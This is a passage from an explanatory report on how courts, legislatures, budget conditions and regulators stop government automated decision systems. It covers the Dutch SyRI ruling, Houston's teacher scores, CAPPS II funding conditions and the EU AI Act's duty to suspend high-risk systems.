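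Review also takes time, and the Government of Canada suggests allowing one to three months. A three-month review of a new tool delays its benefits by three months, which could do serious harm if the tool helps doctors find cancers. For a tool already in use, the harm from delay depends on how the agency uses it during the review. If the fraud tool stays on during a three-month review, the agency will wrongly refuse about 870 more people. An agency could reduce both harms by reviewing new tools during a limited trial, and by restricting a running tool as soon as early results look bad.

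Reviewers who work with the same officials for years may also come to share their view of what is reasonable. This is called capture, and it can happen without bribery. A reviewer may want the next contract, or may not want to hurt people they like. Random assignment and central payment reduce the first motive. Rotating reviewers helps with the second, but each new reviewer knows less about the system and relies more on what the agency chooses to explain.

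Reviewers outside the agency can also lose their independence, since a central office can become too close to the agencies or to the administration that funds it. Repeating some reviews is useful partly because it can reveal this. If the second reviewers keep finding errors that the first ones missed, outsiders can see that the first reviews are unreliable, whatever the reason.

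## Courts, budgets and other outside power to stop a system

None of the reviewers and audit courts described so far could order an agency to switch a system off. If the agency won't do it, the order has to come from a judge, a legislature, a regulator or someone higher in the executive branch. Governments have abandoned quite a few automated systems, and outsiders often had a part in the decision.

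### Why governments abandoned 61 systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, collected 61 cases in which governments paused, cancelled or banned automated decision systems. In 2020 they asked researchers and civil society groups for examples and searched news reports and government documents. They covered Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States, and more than half the cases were in North America. For each case they recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced the decision, about 2.4 on average.

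| Factor | Number of the 61 cases |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| A company's decision to withdraw the system | 3 |
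| Other | 5 |

The top row suggests that governments often stop using systems that don't work, though an agency under pressure may find it easier to call a tool ineffective than to admit it was unlawful. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage and 18 had faced a government review or legal challenge.

Judges played a smaller role than the 19 legal action cases suggest. Nine of those were city council bans on face recognition or predictive policing, so lawsuits and formal complaints contributed to only ten of the 61 cases.

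The selection method also favors publicized cases, because a search of news reports will find systems that journalists criticized and miss those that an agency quietly dropped. Redden and colleagues had no comparison group of systems that survived similar criticism, so their counts can't show how often a lawsuit or newspaper investigation stops a system. Another 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on face recognition, and may not have stopped any system in use.

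A later study, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), found that many harmful algorithms ran for months or years before the public learned of them. How much the owners disclosed, and when, strongly affected how soon the algorithms were abandoned. Chatbots and other stand-alone products were much easier to abandon than algorithms built into a bureaucracy's decisions. When courts ruled that some algorithms for assessing eligibility were illegal, officials had to scramble to build a new process and train human assessors.

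### The Dutch ruling on SyRI

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The social affairs ministry devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it to list people suspected of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

A coalition of civil society groups sued the Dutch state over SyRI in 2018. Dutch law lets organizations sue in the general interest, so the groups didn't have to find someone the system had wrongly flagged. The judges accepted that the government had good reason to fight fraud. But the state would not disclose the risk model or the indicators it used, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how SyRI flagged people.

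In February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020)). The ruling removed the legal basis for using the system. The American Society of International Law described the result as an order to stop using it. The government did not appeal.

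This was a clear victory, but it came about six years after the ministry devised SyRI and two years after the coalition sued. If the benefits agency kept its fraud tool running through a two-year lawsuit, it would wrongly refuse almost 7,000 more people. A court can sometimes suspend a system while the case is still going on, but the people suing usually have to show that they are likely to win, which is difficult when the agency or its vendor holds most of the evidence.

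The ruling also left parliament free to legislate again. A data-sharing bill that opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI" was introduced later in 2020 and became law in 2024.

### Houston's teacher scores

The U.S. Constitution bars government from taking a person's liberty or property, including some public jobs and benefits, without due process of law. To decide what process is due, courts consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to lead to a mistake, how much another safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

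The Houston school district rated teachers with software that estimated how much each teacher had improved students' test scores, and used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. The vendor treated its code as a trade secret, so teachers couldn't check their own scores, and an expert working for their union couldn't reproduce them. The district also would not correct a mistaken score, because that meant paying to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which might have changed other scores.

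In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial but rejected their argument that the vendor's scores were so irrational that using them was unconstitutional in itself. He added that the court could protect the teachers without making the vendor reveal its trade secrets, by overturning the policy of firing teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

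The district settled that October, agreeing not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as teachers had no way to verify them. By then the case had lasted more than three years, and the school board had already let its contract with the vendor lapse.

An applicant whom the fraud tool wrongly flagged could make a similar argument. Rent money matters a great deal to her, 29% of the agency's refusals are wrong, and a review by someone who hasn't seen the score would be fairly cheap. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether people applying for benefits have the same protection as people already receiving them, though many lower courts have said applicants can have it. If she won, the judge would probably order a better review or appeal, which the agency could provide while still using the tool.

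### Suing to enforce an OMB memorandum

The same applicant would find it much harder to enforce the discontinuation requirement. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes OMB's AI memoranda as binding on agencies. They are binding within the executive branch, where OMB can demand explanations and the president can replace officials, but that doesn't mean an outsider can ask a judge to enforce them.

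Suppose the applicant sues because the fraud tool has no impact assessment. She has to show that the missing assessment harmed her, and the agency can reply that the tool would have flagged her anyway. She also has to show that the agency broke a law. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts order an agency to take a specific action that the law requires, but the duty to discontinue is in a memorandum, M-25-21, not a statute. The memorandum disclaims any rights for the public, and courts usually don't let outsiders enforce internal management instructions.

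Courts sometimes hold agencies to their own rules when those rules protect individuals. In M-25-21, the best candidate for such enforcement is probably the requirement for human review and appeal, but the words "when appropriate" give the agency an easy defense. Even if an applicant sued and won, the chief AI officer might then be able to waive the requirement.

OMB has defended its authority to order agencies to stop using AI. During the public consultation on M-24-10, one commenter doubted that any statute gave it this power. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) cited the AI in Government Act of 2020, the Advancing American AI Act and OMB's general authority over information policy. These laws support OMB's power to give the order, but they are much less help to an applicant who wants a court to enforce it.

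The current memorandum, M-25-21, also makes it harder for people to find out that they have a case. Friedler and Selbst note that it dropped M-24-10's requirements to notify people whom AI had negatively affected and to keep an option to opt out. Other laws may still require notice of a decision, but a refusal letter that doesn't mention the fraud score gives the applicant little reason to challenge it.

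Friedler and Selbst were more struck by how much survived the change of administration, including the duty to stop using a non-compliant system. Friedler contributed to the Biden memorandum, so she may be inclined to see its influence in its successor, but the two texts have the same basic structure. The comparison suggests that a rule can outlast a president without being in a statute, but the loss of notice and opt-outs shows that this isn't guaranteed.

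### Conditions on funding

Congress can stop a system by refusing to pay for it. It can forbid an agency to spend any of its budget on a named program, or withhold some of the money until the agency meets a condition. Under the Antideficiency Act, an official who spends money in a way Congress has prohibited can be suspended or fired, and a deliberate violation is a crime. Almost no one is prosecuted, but the agency must report each violation to the president and Congress. In the earlier model of the manager's choice, the Act raises both the probability of detection and the penalty.

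Congress used such a condition on CAPPS II, a system for scoring the risk posed by airline passengers. In a 2003 spending law, it barred the Transportation Security Administration from deploying the system, except as a test, until GAO reported that the agency had met eight conditions. These included an appeals process, an acceptable number of false positives, and protection against abuse and hacking. In February 2004, GAO found that the agency had fully met only the condition requiring it to set up an oversight board.

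The government abandoned CAPPS II later that year. Congress imposed ten similar conditions on its successor, Secure Flight, which did not start until 2009. By then GAO considered nine of the ten generally met.

Congress's restriction on CAPPS II worked better than most of the federal AI rules because the system stayed off by default and the agency that wanted it didn't judge whether it was ready. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, by contrast, the defense secretary can keep a defense program going by certifying it. But Congress acted before airports depended on CAPPS II. Cutting off a system that was already screening every passenger would have been much harder.

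President George W. Bush also disputed the condition when he signed the law. He said he would treat it as advisory because GAO, as Congress's auditor, could not constitutionally block the executive branch from acting. Congress could avoid this objection by setting the condition in law and having GAO only report on it, but the president's officials would then decide whether they had met it.

Funding bans also leave room for evasion. In 2003 Congress ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program for finding terrorists in large collections of personal data. Some of its components continued under other names with classified funding.

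OMB prepares the president's budget and controls when agencies receive much of the money Congress has approved. Commenters on M-24-10 asked it to make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB replied that it had several ways to oversee agencies and didn't consider it "necessary or appropriate to precommit" to that penalty. It also declined to require agencies to publicly name the officials responsible for each part of their compliance plans.

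OMB had some reason for caution. Cutting the benefits agency's budget because the fraud tool lacks an impact assessment could leave the agency with fewer people to write one, and applicants would wait longer. A narrower condition, covering only the money for running the tool, would be less harmful and a more credible threat, but it would do little about a tool that costs almost nothing to run.

### Bills in Congress

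A statute could give the duty to discontinue a firmer basis, and Congress has considered bills that go part of the way. The PREPARED for AI Act, which Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced in 2024, would have required agencies to assess the risks of AI before buying or using it, and to include contract terms on matters such as civil rights and reporting harmful incidents. A Senate committee approved the bill, but it died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

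Some bills introduced since then are narrower. The House committee's bill on the Small Business Administration would require a yearly report on the agency's AI. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would generally bar agencies from buying or using AI from China and other countries that the US considers adversaries. Neither would do much about an American fraud-detection tool that lacks safeguards, because the first bill deals with disclosure and the second with where a model comes from. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

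City councils have acted faster, but they can also reverse their bans. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in 2020 and loosened the ban in 2022. In 2025 The Washington Post reported that the city's police had been receiving live face recognition alerts from a private camera network, despite the remaining restrictions. The police hadn't bought the system, so someone checking the city's contracts could easily have missed it.

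### The European Union's duty to suspend

The EU's AI Act requires deployers (organizations, including public bodies, that use an AI system in their work) to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider or distributor, and the national market surveillance authority, without undue delay.

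The fraud tool would probably count as high-risk, since the Act lists AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. A provider can claim an exception for a listed system that doesn't materially influence decisions, but not if the system profiles individuals. Predicting whether a person is committing fraud is clearly profiling. The manager who called the tool mere support for caseworkers would therefore have a weaker argument than under M-25-21.

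The duty to suspend still begins with the agency's own judgment, and an agency that avoids looking for errors may never have "reason to consider" that the tool is dangerous. But anyone who believes the Act has been violated can complain to the market surveillance authority, which can investigate and order the operator to fix or withdraw the system. If the operator doesn't comply in time, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system, an outside power that US federal agencies don't face.

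Who supervises a public body depends on what it does. Member states choose the authorities for most uses, including benefits. Data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, supervise many high-risk uses in policing, migration and the courts. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. The Act requires these authorities to act independently, but each country decides whether and how much to fine its public bodies. In some countries, an agency might therefore receive an order that isn't backed by a fine.

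Fines on public bodies can also come too late to stop a system. In April 2022 the Dutch data protection authority used existing privacy law to fine the tax administration €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The tax administration had used the list from 2013 until switching it off in February 2020. The fine moved public money from one part of the government to another, so it probably hurt officials less than the publicity did.

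The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to apply to listed uses such as benefits from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Legislators can evidently extend a deadline as easily as OMB did, though they have to do it publicly and by a vote.

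Regulators can also stop an agency's system by putting pressure on its vendor. Canadian privacy commissioners jointly investigated the face recognition company Clearview AI, which then told them it would stop offering its service in Canada. Redden and colleagues include the withdrawal among their 61 cases. No police force had to agree to it, but this approach works only if satisfying the regulator matters more to the vendor than keeping the customer.

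### When promises of self-policing hold

No regulator or court has the staff to supervise every system, so most compliance will depend on what agencies do voluntarily. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), the Clean Air Act study mentioned earlier, used data from 1993 to 2003 to examine when companies kept their promises to police themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that audited themselves and reported and corrected the violations they found.

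Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to self-regulate when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made those promises under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to keep them. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion paper by Toffel and Short, found that self-policing facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators scrutinized them less. But the evidence for both effects came from facilities with clean records, and the paper found none for facilities with worse histories.

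The result about threats seems to conflict with the model in which a bigger penalty makes the manager more likely to stop. One possible explanation is that threats persuade reluctant companies to make promises they don't believe in, while frequent inspection makes it harder for any company to neglect its promises. But companies weren't randomly assigned to be threatened or frequently inspected, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern.

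Federal agencies' AI compliance plans resemble these promises in some ways. OMB required every agency to produce one, so having a plan is little evidence that an agency is committed to it. Agencies also lack regular outside inspection, which seemed to help the facilities most. The results for facilities with poor compliance records probably apply best to agencies. An agency that deleted safeguard information or missed earlier deadlines shouldn't get lighter checks because it has promised to improve, while an agency with a clean record might reasonably get them.

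### Stops that have little to do with risk

People who can stop a dangerous system can usually also stop a safe one. Procurement problems, ownership problems or a company's decision to withdraw contributed to the cancellation in up to nine of Redden and colleagues' 61 cases. These reasons are often legitimate, but other agencies can't learn from them whether the tool was harmful.

Funding powers are especially easy to use for other purposes. In 2019 OMB withheld security aid that Congress had approved for Ukraine, and in January 2020 GAO concluded that the withholding was illegal because OMB had acted for policy reasons. If OMB could also withhold money over missing AI safeguards, an administration could enforce the rule strictly against programs it disliked and ignore the same gaps in others. This concern is realistic, since a judge found that the order to stop using Anthropic's products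 was retaliation.

A legislature can misuse its power in the same way, and a ban on a whole technology may remove useful tools along with harmful ones. Congress's condition on CAPPS II was harder to misuse because the law listed what the system had to achieve. Anyone could compare GAO's findings with that list, and the system's supporters knew what they had to fix.
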